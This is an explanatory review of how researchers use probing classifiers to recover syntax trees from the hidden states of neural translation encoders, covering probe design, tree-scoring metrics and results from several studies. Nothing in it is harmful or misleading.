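# Recovering syntax trees from the representations of translation models and grammar-trained networks

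## What does it mean to read a parse tree out of a translation model?

Neural machine translation trains a single network to translate sentences from one language into another, using a large collection of source sentences paired with their translations. These pairs don't label the nouns or mark which verb goes with which subject. Since Shi, Padhi and Knight opened the question in 2016, researchers have nevertheless looked for the source sentence's grammar inside such networks. They usually use a probe, a second, much smaller model that tries to predict grammatical facts from the translation network's internal vectors. A good enough probe can produce the sentence's parse tree, the diagram of how its words group together and depend on one another, from those vectors alone. How much this reveals about the translation network depends on what the probe can compute and exactly what it has to predict.

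### The network under study

A translation network has two parts. The encoder reads the source sentence and turns it into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The decoder writes the translation one word at a time, using those vectors and the words it has already written.

Suppose the source sentence is "The dogs near the gate bark". A recurrent encoder goes through it word by word. It holds a vector, the hidden state, and at each new word $x_t$ it computes the next hidden state from that word and the previous state:

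$$h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1})$$

The function $f$ is the same at every step, and training sets its weights. Simple recurrent networks have trouble carrying information across long stretches of text, so translation systems commonly used a variant called the long short-term memory network (LSTM). An LSTM has an extra memory vector and learned gates that control how much of that memory to erase, update and pass on at each word.

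Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, built a translator from two four-layer LSTMs, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder read the English sentence in reverse order, which made training easier, and its final state of 8,000 numbers was the decoder's only information about the source. They trained the model on 12 million sentence pairs to raise the log probability of the correct French sentence given the English one, an objective that does not involve parse trees.

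Squeezing a sentence of any length into one vector of fixed size looked like a bottleneck to Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. Their remedy was attention. The encoder keeps the hidden states of all the source words, and for each output word $i$ the decoder computes a fresh weighted sum of them:

$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

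The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive and add up to one. A small network, trained along with the rest of the model, sets them by scoring how well source position $j$ fits what the decoder is about to output. Bahdanau and colleagues also ran two recurrent networks over the source, one in each direction, and concatenated their states at every word.

Both changes affect where syntax can be found. Without attention, the final state has to contain all the structural information the decoder needs. With attention, that information can stay in the states for the words it concerns. A left-to-right encoder computes the state for "dogs" before it reads "bark", so that state cannot record that "dogs" is the subject of "bark". The joined state of a two-directional encoder can record this, because it also depends on the words that come after "dogs".

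Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped recurrence altogether. Their network, the transformer, starts with one vector per position and adds a signal for the position itself, since nothing else would mark word order. The encoder then passes these vectors through six layers. Each layer begins with self-attention, in which every position forms a "query" vector, compares it with a "key" vector from every position, and collects a weighted sum of their "value" vectors:

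$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, and the softmax turns raw scores into positive weights that sum to one. Attention lets the position for "bark" draw on "dogs" in a single step, whereas a recurrent encoder has to carry information about "dogs" through every word in between. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately. This produces one hidden state for each position at each layer, and in the base version of the transformer each hidden state is a vector of 512 numbers.

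### Why syntax was expected to matter

A French translation of the example is "Les chiens près du portail aboient". The verb is plural because its subject, "chiens", is plural. A system that matched the verb to the nearest noun, the singular "portail", would wrongly write "aboie". Word order raises similar problems, since translation can require moving whole phrases, and a translator has to know where a phrase begins and ends.

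*On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues, 2019) describes more than a decade of work on translation systems built around syntax, which had notable success with languages such as Chinese and German, whose sentence structure differs a lot from that of English. Those systems used syntax trees, whereas the neural systems that overtook them in translation competitions were given only strings of text.

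The neural systems could translate correctly without having rediscovered trees, so whether they did is an empirical question. A rule like "make the verb agree with the first noun" also gets the French sentence right, and a network with enough data could learn many such shortcuts.

### Two trees for one sentence

Linguists draw the structure of a sentence in two main ways. A constituency tree groups words into nested, labelled phrases:

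```
S (sentence)
├─ NP (noun phrase)
│  ├─ NP: The dogs
│  └─ PP (prepositional phrase)
│     ├─ near
│     └─ NP: the gate
└─ VP (verb phrase): bark
```

Every word in a parse tree is nested in a chain of phrases. For "gate", the chain is NP, PP, NP, S, from the smallest phrase to the largest. An ancestor label is the label a given number of levels above a word, and it is a convenient target for a probe.

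A dependency tree has no phrases. It links each word to the word it depends on:

```
bark
└─ dogs
   ├─ The
   └─ gate
      ├─ near
      └─ the
```

"Dogs" is one link from "bark" in this tree and "gate" is two, although "gate" is next to "bark" in the string and "dogs" is four words away. A probe that has learned only how close words are in the string will get both pairs wrong, which is why sentences with this structure are so common in the field.

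The drawing follows Universal Dependencies, a scheme that attaches a preposition to its noun. The older Stanford Dependencies scheme attaches "near" to "dogs" and "gate" to "near", so "gate" is three links from "bark". Neither tree is the only correct one, and Hewitt and Manning (2019) call such choices somewhat arbitrary in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. Scores measured against different schemes are not directly comparable.

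Constituency trees have a close relative in formal language theory, the context-free grammar. This is a set of rules that rewrite one symbol as a sequence of symbols. Three of them cover most of the example:

- S → NP VP
- NP → NP PP
- PP → P NP

Further rules expand simple noun phrases and introduce the words. Symbols such as S and NP are nonterminals, which stand for phrases and never appear in the finished string. "Context-free" means that an NP can be rewritten in the same ways whatever surrounds it. The second rule has NP on both sides, so it can apply any number of times, giving strings such as "The dogs near the gate behind the house bark". Each application moves "dogs" and "bark" further apart in the string, but they stay one link apart in the dependency tree. An experimenter who generates strings from such a grammar automatically has the tree behind each one. For ordinary English,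 somebody has to annotate the trees by hand or trust a parser.

### How probing works

The procedure is much the same from study to study.

1. Train the translation network in the ordinary way, then freeze it, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run annotated sentences through it and store the hidden states, from one layer or from several.
3. Train a small classifier to predict the annotation from the stored vectors.
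4. Test the classifier on sentences it has not seen.
5. Compare its score with baselines.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, puts this in symbols. The original network is a function $f$ from an input $x$ to an output, and $f_l(x)$ is its representation of $x$ at layer $l$. The probe is a second function $g$ from $f_l(x)$ to a linguistic property $z$. The two functions are trained on separate datasets, and only the probe's contains grammatical annotations, so the probe is trained on thousands of trees that the translation network never receives. For one of their tasks, Belinkov and colleagues trained a probe on 41,586 annotated English sentences and tested it on 2,407.

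A popular source of annotation is the Penn Treebank, whose *Wall Street Journal* portion comes with hand-made trees. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, use its standard division, training on sections 2 to 21 and testing on section 23. Many networks split words into smaller pieces, so a single word can have several hidden states. Experimenters then average these states or take the last one.

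A probe's accuracy, such as 90% on part-of-speech tagging, means very little without a baseline for comparison. The crudest is the majority-class baseline, which gives every word the most common label. A much tougher one is the most-frequent-tag baseline, which ignores context and gives each word the label it usually had in the training data. This is practically always right for "the", but it might well label "bark" a noun, as in the bark of a tree, which would be wrong in the example sentence. A probe that beats this baseline is using information in the vectors beyond the identity of the word.

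Other comparisons include the same network with random weights (the untrained baseline) and a model trained directly on the grammatical task, without frozen vectors. The directly trained model gives an idea of how high a score could reasonably go.

### Linear and non-linear probes

Let $h$ be a hidden state. A linear probe multiplies it by a matrix, adds a constant vector, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities for the possible labels:

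$$p = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Logistic regression is a probe of this kind. A probe with one hidden layer does more:

$$p = \text{softmax}\big(W_2 \max(0,\; W_1 h + b_1) + b_2\big)$$

The $\max$ sets negative numbers to zero, which lets the probe compute new features from existing ones. The part inside the softmax has the same form as the feed-forward step in a transformer layer, so this type of probe in effect adds another half-layer of processing to the network under study.

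A toy example shows why a hidden layer can help. Suppose one number in the vector, $a$, is 1 if the subject is plural and 0 if it is singular, and another, $b$, encodes the same for the verb. The probe must detect whether subject and verb agree, meaning $a = b$. A linear probe computes a score $ua + vb + c$, which should be positive for agreement and negative otherwise. The two cases of agreement, (0,0) and (1,1), require $c > 0$ and $u + v + c > 0$, which add up to $u + v + 2c > 0$. The two cases of disagreement require $u + c < 0$ and $v + c < 0$, which add up to $u + v + 2c < 0$. These results contradict each other, so no linear probe can detect agreement from $a$ and $b$. A probe with a hidden layer can compute $\max(0, a-b) + \max(0, b-a)$, which is 0 when the two agree and 1 when they don't.

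So the hidden-layer probe would score 100% on a property that the vector doesn't represent explicitly, by combining other information in the vector. A claim that a network encodes syntax *linearly* therefore needs results from linear probes, and a high score from a hidden-layer probe isn't enough.

Belinkov reports the argument that the most powerful probe gives the best estimate of how much information the vectors contain. That seems right, but it is a different question from the one here. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) also notes the worry that a large probe may simply "learn the task" itself.

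The word "probe" in a paper's title doesn't tell the reader whether the classifier is linear. Belinkov and colleagues used logistic regression, which is linear, in 2019. A 2017 study of word forms in translation networks used a classifier with one hidden layer, and Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* takes that study as its example of the method. Linear probes can also be large. When Belinkov and colleagues joined the states of all four encoder layers in both directions, each word was represented by 4,000 numbers. One task had 1,272 possible labels, so its matrix $W$ has about five million entries.

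### Labels, links and whole trees

Reports that a network "knows syntax" can rest on results of very different strength.

The weakest form of reading out a tree is predicting a label for each word. The label may be a part of speech, an ancestor label, or a supertag, which is a detailed tag that states how the word combines with its neighbours. The supertag of "near" in the example is (NP\NP)/NP, which means the word combines with a noun phrase on its right, then one on its left, to form a larger noun phrase. Supertags carry so much structure that Belinkov and colleagues describe assigning them as almost equivalent to parsing. But the probe labels each word separately, so the labels may not fit together.

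Predicting a link is harder, because the probe has to judge pairs of words. Accuracy over all pairs can also be misleading. A 25-word sentence has 300 pairs and only 24 links, so a classifier that always answers "no link" is right 92% of the time. In an easier version of the task, the probe receives two words known to be linked and predicts only the type of link, such as subject or object. This is label prediction again, because the tree is already given.

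Linear probes are also poorly suited to link prediction. If a linear map is applied to the two concatenated hidden states, the score is the sum of one term that depends on the first word and another that depends on the second. The same word then scores highest as a partner for "bark" and for every other word in the sentence (except itself). To avoid this, the probe needs some way to multiply the two vectors. *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2020) describes a design that gives a feed-forward classifier both vectors and their element-by-element product. The paper also notes that a classifier that looks at one pair at a time may pick links that don't form a tree.

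Recovering the whole tree is the strongest result. Six words can be joined into a tree in 1,296 ways, ignoring the direction of the links, and the probe has to pick one. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe does this with a single linear map, fitted so that the squared distance between two mapped word vectors matches the number of links between those words in the parse tree. It then connects all the words using the set of links with the smallest total distance, which always gives a tree.

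### Scoring a recovered tree

For dependency trees the usual measure is the undirected unlabelled attachment score, or UUAS. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, write it as

$$\text{UUAS} = \frac{|E_{\text{pred}} \cap E_{\text{gold}}|}{|E_{\text{gold}}|}$$

where $E_{\text{gold}}$ is the set of links in the reference tree and $E_{\text{pred}}$ the set in the predicted one. Direction and type of link don't count, and neither does punctuation.

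The example has five links: The–dogs, dogs–bark, dogs–gate, near–gate and the–gate. A probe that links each word to the next gets only The–dogs and the–gate right, for a UUAS of 2/5, or 40%. That is a high score for a method that uses no grammar, and Hewitt and Manning include it among their baselines. A better probe might find every link except dogs–bark, linking "bark" to "gate" instead. It would score 4/5, or 80%, despite missing the link between the verb and its subject, which is arguably the most important one for translation. Because UUAS counts all links equally, Vigneaux and colleagues also compute the score separately for each grammatical relation.

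Constituency trees are scored by labelled F1. A predicted phrase is correct if it covers exactly the same words as a phrase in the reference tree and has the same label. Precision ($P$) is the share of predicted phrases that are correct, recall ($R$) is the share of reference phrases that appear in the predicted tree, and F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$.

The reference tree for the example has six phrases: S over the whole sentence, NP over "The dogs near the gate", NP over "The dogs", PP over "near the gate", NP over "the gate", and VP over "bark". Suppose a probe wrongly attaches "near the gate" to the verb, as if the barking happened there. It predicts five phrases: S, NP over "The dogs", VP over "near the gate bark", PP over "near the gate", and NP over "the gate". Four of these are correct, so precision is 4/5, recall is 4/6, and F1 is 8/11, or about 73%.

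In a dependency parse, the same misreading moves one link and gives a UUAS of 80%. A single error can therefore produce an F1 of 73 and a UUAS of 80, so scores on the two measures are not directly comparable.

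## How much of the tree is in the encoder's summary of a sentence?

A translation network without attention is a good place to start looking for trees, because the encoder's final state has to contain everything the decoder will use from the source sentence. For this reason, Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016) left attention out of the two networks they trained for *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?* One translated English into French and the other translated English into German. Each was an LSTM with two layers of 1,000 units, trained on 4 million sentence pairs.

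They trained three more networks of the same design for comparison. Two were autoencoders, one copying ordinary English sentences and the other copying sentences with their words scrambled. Copying doesn't obviously require any grammar, so these served as lower bounds. The upper bound was a network that "translated" English into parse trees.

The idea of treating parsing as translation came from Vinyals, Kaiser and colleagues (2014), in *Grammar as a Foreign Language*. They turned each tree into a string by going through it from the top, left to right, opening a bracket where a phrase starts and closing it where the phrase ends. "The dogs near the gate bark" comes out roughly like this, with part-of-speech tags in place of the words:

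```
(S (NP (NP DT NNS )NP (PP IN (NP DT NN )NP )PP )NP (VP VBP )VP )S
```

An attention-free LSTM can learn to write such strings, but it needs a huge number of examples. The one that Vinyals and colleagues trained on the 40,000 hand-annotated sentences of the *Wall Street Journal* treebank scored below 70 F1. When they added about 7 million sentences annotated with an existing parser, it reached 90.5. Shi and colleagues used the same method with 162,000 treebank sentences and 8 million automatically parsed ones, and their parser network scored 89.6.

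### Five labels and a linear probe

The first half of the study is about three labels for each sentence and two for each word. Shi and colleagues would label the example sentence as active (not passive), non-past (not past) and NP-VP, which is the sequence of phrases directly under the top S. They kept the 19 most frequent sequences and put all the others into a twentieth class. The word labels are the part of speech (45 classes) and the type of the smallest phrase that contains the word (24 classes), which is NP for "gate" and PP for "near".

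All the probes in this half were linear logistic regressions. The probes for sentence labels were trained on 9,000 sentences and tested on 1,000, and their input was $c_n$, the encoder's state after the last word. The probes for the labels of word $i$ were trained on more than 80,000 words, and their input was $c_i$, the state just after that word. These states are the LSTM's memory vectors, and each of the two layers has its own. The encoder reads in one direction, so $c_i$ contains no information about later words.

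On a test set of 1,000 sentences, the probe identified voice with 92.8% accuracy from the French translation encoder's states and 82.7% from those of the ordinary English autoencoder. Always guessing "active" would have scored 82.8%, so the autoencoder's states gave no improvement over guessing.

The full comparison of all five networks gave similar results. On voice and tense, accuracy was about 95% for the parser network and both translation networks, while the autoencoders scored close to the majority-class baseline. On the other three labels, every network beat that baseline, but the translation networks were still much more accurate than the autoencoders.

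The autoencoder's final state still contains the information needed to identify the sentence's voice. The autoencoder copied very accurately, scoring 89.1 on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how far the output overlaps with a reference text. Its final state must therefore contain nearly all the words in nearly the right order, and from these anyone can work out whether the sentence is passive. Shi and colleagues similarly point out that one could recover the whole tree by using the autoencoder's own decoder to get the sentence back and then running an ordinary parser on it. But the probe found no weighted sum of the state's 1,000 numbers that separates active from passive sentences, although it did find one in the translation encoder. This part of the study is therefore much more about how a network stores syntax than about whether the syntax is present.

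The two layers of the translation encoders differed somewhat. Probes for part of speech and smallest phrase did better on the lower layer, and probes for the sentence labels, especially tense, did better on the upper one. Shi and colleagues suggest that the lower layer keeps local features and the upper layer stores more global, abstract ones, though two layers are weak evidence of a trend.

To find out how many of the 1,000 units a probe needs, they also trained the logistic regression on all of them, removed the units with the smallest weights, and retrained, repeating this until ten were left. For voice and tense, ten units did almost as well as 1,000. For labels with many classes, accuracy fell a lot. Some of that fall is expected, since ten numbers are few for telling 45 parts of speech apart. But when the part-of-speech probe used the lower layer, accuracy fell much less for the parser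 network than for the translation networks. So a small group of units seems to specialise in parts of speech in a network that has to output them, while translation networks spread the same information over many units.

### Writing out the tree with a new decoder

Logistic regression can't produce a tree, so for the second half Shi and colleagues froze the French network's encoder and replaced its French decoder with a new one that had random weights. They trained this decoder to write bracketed trees, using the same 8 million parsed sentences as for the parser network. They repeated the procedure with the German encoder and the two autoencoders, and tested everything on the 2,416 sentences of section 23 of the treebank.

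The encoder is frozen, so the new decoder is a probe, but a very powerful one. It is an LSTM trained on about twice as many trees as the encoder had sentence pairs. Shi and colleagues call it "highly non-linear" and expect this to raise the scores, so they draw their conclusions from comparing the encoders, not from absolute scores alone. All four frozen encoders got the same kind of decoder and the same training trees, so any difference in the results has to come from the encoders' vectors.

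Besides labelled F1, they used tree edit distance, the minimum total weight of the node deletions, insertions and renamings needed to turn the predicted tree into the reference tree. Deleting a node attaches its children to its parent. Suppose a decoder makes the mistake from the previous section and attaches "near the gate" to the verb. Repairing the tree takes three edits: delete the VP over "near the gate bark", insert a VP over "bark" alone, and insert an NP over "The dogs near the gate". If each edit has a weight of 1, the distance is 3. The distance is 0 for a perfect tree and can be larger for longer sentences, which allow more mistakes.

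Tree edit distance has the practical advantage of working for any well-formed tree. The F1 software accepts only trees with exactly as many leaves as the sentence has words, and many of the trees failed this test.

| What the encoder learned to do | Labelled F1 | Trees accepted for F1 (of 2,416) | Average tree edit distance | F1 on 569 shared sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy scrambled English | 46.6 | 818 | 34.4 | 58.7 |
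| Copy English | 59.4 | 796 | 31.3 | 70.9 |
| Translate into French | 79.3 | 1,093 | 17.8 | 86.6 |
| Translate into German | 80.3 | 974 | 17.1 | 85.4 |
| Parse | 89.6 | 2,362 | 11.5 | 93.8 |

The F1 of 79.3 for French comes from only 45% of the test sentences, probably the easier ones, since a decoder without attention has trouble with long sentences. The other F1 scores in that column come from different subsets, so the scores are hard to compare.

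The decoders often got the number of words wrong, even though *Neural sequence models* (Shi, 2018) found that a similar English-French encoder keeps very accurate track of how many words it has read. A linear fit on that encoder's memory vectors explained 99% of the variation in length for the lower layer and 98% for the upper. But a fit that good can still be off by a word, and one leaf too many or too few disqualifies a tree.

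Tree edit distance covers nearly all the sentences, because 2,415 of the French encoder's trees and 2,340 of the German encoder's were well-formed. It supports the same conclusion as F1. The French encoder closes 66% of the gap between the ordinary English autoencoder and the parser network on F1, and 68% on tree edit distance. As a further check, perplexity measures how well each decoder predicts the next symbol of the reference tree, regardless of how many leaves the decoder's own output has. A perfect score is 1. On section 22, the parser network had a perplexity of 1.18, the French encoder 1.38, the German encoder 1.41 and the ordinary English autoencoder 1.77.

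Shi and colleagues also compared the networks on the 569 sentences for which all five had produced an acceptable tree. This makes the comparison fair, but only for short sentences, since the 569 average 12.5 words, against 23.5 in the whole test set. The French encoder again closes about two thirds of the gap (69%). It is slightly ahead of the German one here but was slightly behind before, so little should be concluded from their order.

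The autoencoder for scrambled English scored 58.7 on these sentences, which is high for a network that never trained on a grammatical sentence. A decoder trained on 8 million trees has learned what English trees usually look like and can presumably guess much of a short one. So part of the 86.6 for French owes little to the syntax the encoder captures, and the margin over the autoencoders is a better measure of that syntax than the score itself.

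### What the recovered trees get wrong

To find out what was missing from the trees, Shi and colleagues used a tool from *Parser Showdown at the Wall Street Corral* (Kummerfeld, Hall and colleagues, 2012). Counting wrong phrases can be misleading, because one mistake often produces several. The paper gives the example "He was named chief executive officer of Applied in 1986", where a parser that attaches "in 1986" to "Applied" instead of to the verb phrase gets seven phrases wrong, four extra and three missing. The tool repairs the tree by moving, adding and deleting parts of it, and then assigns all the errors that one repair fixes to a single cause.

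On the 569 shared sentences, the trees from the French encoder had 1.4 times as many errors from misplaced prepositional phrases as the parser network's trees, and 1.1 times as many from coordination (phrases joined by words such as "and"). On these two classic parsing difficulties, the translation encoder was not far behind a network trained to parse. But its trees had 2.5 times as many errors from mislabeled phrases.

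Of the eleven error types that Shi and colleagues list, "sense confusion" accounts for roughly half of the extra errors in the French encoder's trees compared with the parser network's. It occurs when the decoder gives the main word of a phrase the wrong part of speech and so gets the phrase wrong. In one example, the decoder tagged the preposition "beyond" as an adverb, and the prepositional phrase was missing from the tree. The French encoder's trees had about 0.95 of these errors per sentence, almost 17 times the parser network's rate of 0.057.

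Much of what the summary vector lacks is detail about individual words. The decoder got 87% of the parts of speech right with the French encoder and 96% with the parser network's own encoder, and its mistakes there led to mistakes in the surrounding phrases. This makes sense because a fixed-size vector has to represent every word of the sentence, and whether "beyond" is a preposition or an adverb may not matter much for choosing a French word.

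A low ratio indicates that an encoder is good at coordination only when its trees as a whole are good, as they were for the two translation encoders. The scrambled-English autoencoder had only about a fifth as many coordination errors as the parser network, but this is probably because its trees were so bad that the tool attributed the errors to other causes, rather than because it was better at coordination.

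### A larger test of sentence vectors

Two years later Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, ran a bigger set of tests on the same kind of summary. They trained translation networks without attention on about 2 million sentence pairs each, from English into French, German and Finnish. Their LSTM encoders had two layers of 512 units, read the sentence in both directions, and took ready-made word vectors as input. One version used the last state as the sentence vector. Another used max-pooling, which takes the largest value each unit reached at any word.

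Two of their ten tasks concern the tree directly. One, taken from Shi and colleagues, is to predict the sequence of phrases directly under the top S, again with 20 classes. "Then very dark gray letters on a black screen appeared", for instance, has an adverb phrase, a noun phrase and a verb phrase at the top. The other is to predict tree depth, the number of levels on the longest path from the top of the tree to a word. Depth ranges from 5 to 12 in their data, and they chose the sentences so that long ones weren't automatically deep.

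They used 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences for each task, with trees from the Stanford Parser. One of the researchers checked 200 sentences per task by hand and found 84% of the parser's labels correct on both of these tasks, so about 84% is the highest score a probe could get without reproducing the parser's mistakes. Their main results come from a non-linear probe with one hidden layer, but they repeated everything with logistic regression. The table gives the accuracy of both probes, in per cent, for the encoders that use the last state.

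| Sentence vector | Tree depth, linear | Tree depth, hidden layer | Top phrases, linear | Top phrases, hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (most frequent class) | 17.9 | 17.9 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Average of the word vectors | 32.3 | 37.1 | 63.1 | 68.1 |
| Untrained LSTM | 24.6 | 28.5 | 74.1 | 76.3 |
| Autoencoder | 28.2 | 35.6 | 72.5 | 78.2 |
| Translation into French | 35.8 | 42.4 | 79.8 | 81.6 |
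| Translation into German | 35.2 | 42.1 | 80.1 | 81.8 |
| Translation into Finnish | 35.2 | 40.8 | 79.3 | 81.3 |
| Writing out trees | 46.4 | 59.6 | 88.5 | 89.4 |

For the top-level phrases, the linear probe loses two points or less to the non-linear one on every translation encoder in the table. Both come close to the 84% ceiling. The broad outline of the sentence is thus available to a linear probe, as Shi and colleagues had found with a smaller test. (The tree-writing network exceeds the ceiling because it learned from the same parser that supplied the labels, and so learned to repeat its mistakes. Shi and colleagues avoided this problem in their test of whole trees by scoring them against the hand-made trees of the treebank.)

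For tree depth, by contrast, the hidden layer adds between five and seven points for the translation encoders, but accuracy still reaches only about half the ceiling. The French encoder does better with max-pooling, at 45.7% with the linear probe and 51.7% with the hidden layer, but the gap between the probes remains. Conneau and colleagues observe that, for this encoder, the hidden layer helps most on the tasks that arguably need the most nuanced linguistic knowledge.

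The encoder could have much of the tree below the top level and still get these low scores. Depth is a maximum over all the paths in the tree, which is a non-linear quantity, and a network can represent every phrase correctly without storing it. Even for the tree-writing network, which was trained to produce whole trees, a linear probe gets the depth right only 46.4% of the time. The depth scores are therefore compatible with the 80 F1 that Shi and colleagues got from a non-linear decoder, but they don't support the idea that the full nesting is encoded linearly.

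Shi and colleagues didn't include an untrained LSTM as a baseline, and it does surprisingly well. With random weights on top of ready-made word vectors, it allows a linear probe to identify the top-level phrases 74.1% of the time. Training on translation into French raises this by less than six points, while training as an autoencoder lowers it slightly, to 72.5%. Learning to copy can evidently make syntax harder to read off than it was before training, so an autoencoder isn't a true lower bound, and this may explain some of the gap between translation and copying in the 2016 study. How much training adds also depends on how the sentence vector is made. With max-pooling, translation into French improves the linear score for top-level phrases by almost twelve points over the untrained network, but the score for depth by less than three.

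The two studies disagree about tense in the autoencoder. Shi and colleagues found that its tense accuracy was almost the same as always predicting the majority class, whereas Conneau and colleagues got 80.0% with a linear probe on a task where guessing gives 50%. Conneau and colleagues had eleven times as many training sentences, equal numbers of past and present ones, and word vectors that already carry information about tense, any of which could explain the difference. Shi and colleagues' probe had 1,000 weights and could easily have missed a weak signal with 9,000 examples and skewed labels.

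A more serious problem for Shi and colleagues is that predicting tense hardly requires syntax. A linear probe on averaged word vectors, which discard word order, scores 87.8%, slightly more than the 86.0% for the French encoder. A probe can succeed without identifying the main verb because verbs in a sentence tend to share a tense. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence.

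Conneau and colleagues also point out that it isn't clear whether the 2016 tests controlled for sentence length, or for words that appear in both the training and test sentences. I think it is fair to infer from the autoencoders that length can't explain the result for voice.

The autoencoder that Conneau and colleagues trained stores length more accurately than their translation encoders do, yet the autoencoder in the 2016 study gave no gain on voice. Vocabulary is harder to rule out as an explanation. In another of the ten tasks, a linear probe had to identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contained. It succeeded 55.6% of the time with the French encoder and 23.3% with the autoencoder. Individual words are easier to read from a translation encoder, so a probe for voice may partly have picked up words such as "was" and "by". The results on top-level phrases are better evidence of structure,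 because the French encoder beats the average of the word vectors by almost 17 points on that task.

The target language made little difference in either study. Shi and colleagues saw no large differences between their French and German encoders, and in the later study Finnish, whose grammar is much less like English, gave nearly the same scores as French. Conneau and colleagues also ran the probes after each round of training. The syntax scores levelled off early while translation quality kept improving, so what the networks learned later was mostly something other than syntax.

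All of these encoders come from rather weak translation models. When Conneau and colleagues added attention to their LSTM, its BLEU score for French rose from about 27 to 39.

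## Which layers of a translation encoder hold syntax?

In an encoder with attention, a probe can test for the tree one word at a time, and comparing layers shows how deep in the network each part of the tree appears. Shi and colleagues found that word labels were easier to predict from the lower of their two layers and sentence labels from the upper one. Later studies mostly used encoders with four or six layers, and which layers they found syntax in depended a good deal on what the probe predicted.

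### Labels one, two and three levels up

Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2018), in *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax*, trained an English-German translator with attention and a four-layer LSTM encoder that read the sentence in both directions. They then trained a separate probe on each layer to predict a word's part of speech and the labels of its parent, grandparent and great-grandparent constituents. For "gate" in "The dogs near the gate bark", these three labels are NP, PP and NP.

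The probes were non-linear, with one hidden layer of 300 units. Each probe received the vector of a single word, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from the encoder. The baseline gives each word its most frequent label. The table shows accuracy in per cent. Layer 0 is the context-free word vector that enters the encoder.

| Label | Baseline | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
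|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88.0 | 86.2 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 91.9 | 92.0 |
| Parent | 81.9 | 80.2 | 89.8 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 90.8 |
| Grandparent | 54.2 | 53.7 | 70.7 | 73.1 | 75.7 | 77.8 |
| Great-grandparent | 45.1 | 43.6 | 56.3 | 59.1 | 63.0 | 67.5 |

The higher the label is in the tree, the more the deeper layers matter. Part-of-speech prediction does not improve after layer 1. For the parent label, about a tenth of the total improvement over layer 0 comes after layer 1. The share is three tenths for the grandparent and nearly half for the great-grandparent. This makes sense if each layer builds on the one below. The words next to "gate" are enough to tell that it belongs to a noun phrase, but its great-grandparent label depends on whether "near the gate" modifies "dogs" or the verb. Blevins and colleagues found a similar order in networks trained on three other tasks, including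 language modelling.

The exact position of the peaks is less informative. The parent label's best layer beats the next by only 0.05 points. Accuracy on the two higher labels was still rising at layer 4, the encoder's last, so this experiment can't show where it would have peaked. Even at that layer, the probe got about a third of the great-grandparent labels wrong. Because the probe had a hidden layer, these results don't show that the labels are encoded linearly.

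### Links between words peak early

The same study also tested dependency links, with quite different results for the translation encoder. For every word in a dependency treebank, Blevins and colleagues made one pair with the word it depends on and another with a random word from the same sentence. A non-linear probe took the two words' vectors and their element-by-element product, and predicted whether the words were linked. Guessing gives 50%. The probe scored 61% on layer 0, 73% on layer 1, and 63% on each of layers 2, 3 and 4. On an LSTM trained as a dependency parser, the probe's accuracy kept rising up to the last layer, where it reached 95%.

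Blevins and colleagues don't explain the drop after layer 1. One possibility is that the probe mostly detects whether two words are close. This would work fairly well, because a word is usually closer to the word it depends on than to a random word. The first layer probably contains a lot of information about adjacent words. Deeper layers could then replace some of it with information that ancestor labels need, such as that "gate" is in a prepositional phrase modifying a noun, without recording that the noun is "dogs".

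An accuracy of 73% is far too low to recover a syntax tree. If the probe made mistakes equally often on linked and unlinked word pairs, it would find about 18 of the 24 links in a 25-word sentence and add about 75 false ones.

### A linear probe on each layer

Belinkov and colleagues used logistic regression throughout, so their results do bear on linear encoding. Their encoders were also bidirectional LSTMs, usually with four layers. The probe had to predict either a word's supertag or the type of dependency link between two words, such as subject or object. It labelled links much more accurately from the combined states of all four layers than a baseline that chose the most frequent label for each pair of words.

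| Source language | Baseline (%) | Linear probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| German | 69.0 | 91.5 |
| Czech | 68.6 | 91.8 |
| Russian | 59.4 | 89.6 |
| English | 67.1 | 93.4 |
| French | 72.4 | 94.4 |

A linear probe on the translation network's states reached 91.9% on English supertags, against a baseline of 72.1%. A dedicated supertagger from 2015 scored 93.1%.

The link-labelling result needs careful interpretation because the probe was always given two words known to be linked, in the right order, and a linear probe can't check how two words fit together. Its strong performance suggests that a word's own state already contains much information about its role, for example that "dogs" is a subject. This is consistent with Blevins and colleagues' finding that deep layers were good for predicting labels but poor for predicting links.

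When Belinkov and colleagues probed the layers separately, the top of the encoder was usually best for syntax. Layer 4 gave the highest accuracy on link types for every encoder except the French one, where layer 3 did. For supertags, layers 3 and 4 beat the lower layers, and layer 4 was best in all cases but one. But layer 1 was best for properties of word forms, such as case, gender and tense. Joining all the layers worked better than any single layer for both syntax and word forms, so some of the information is spread across layers.

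Deeper layers help most with links that tend to be long or loose. Going from layer 1 to layer 4 improved accuracy by up to 20–25% for some types, including subordinate clauses, appositions and the links between coordinated phrases. Accuracy also improved consistently for subjects and objects. It hardly improved for links to articles, such as the one between "the" and "gate", or to auxiliary verbs, since these links are short and rarely ambiguous.

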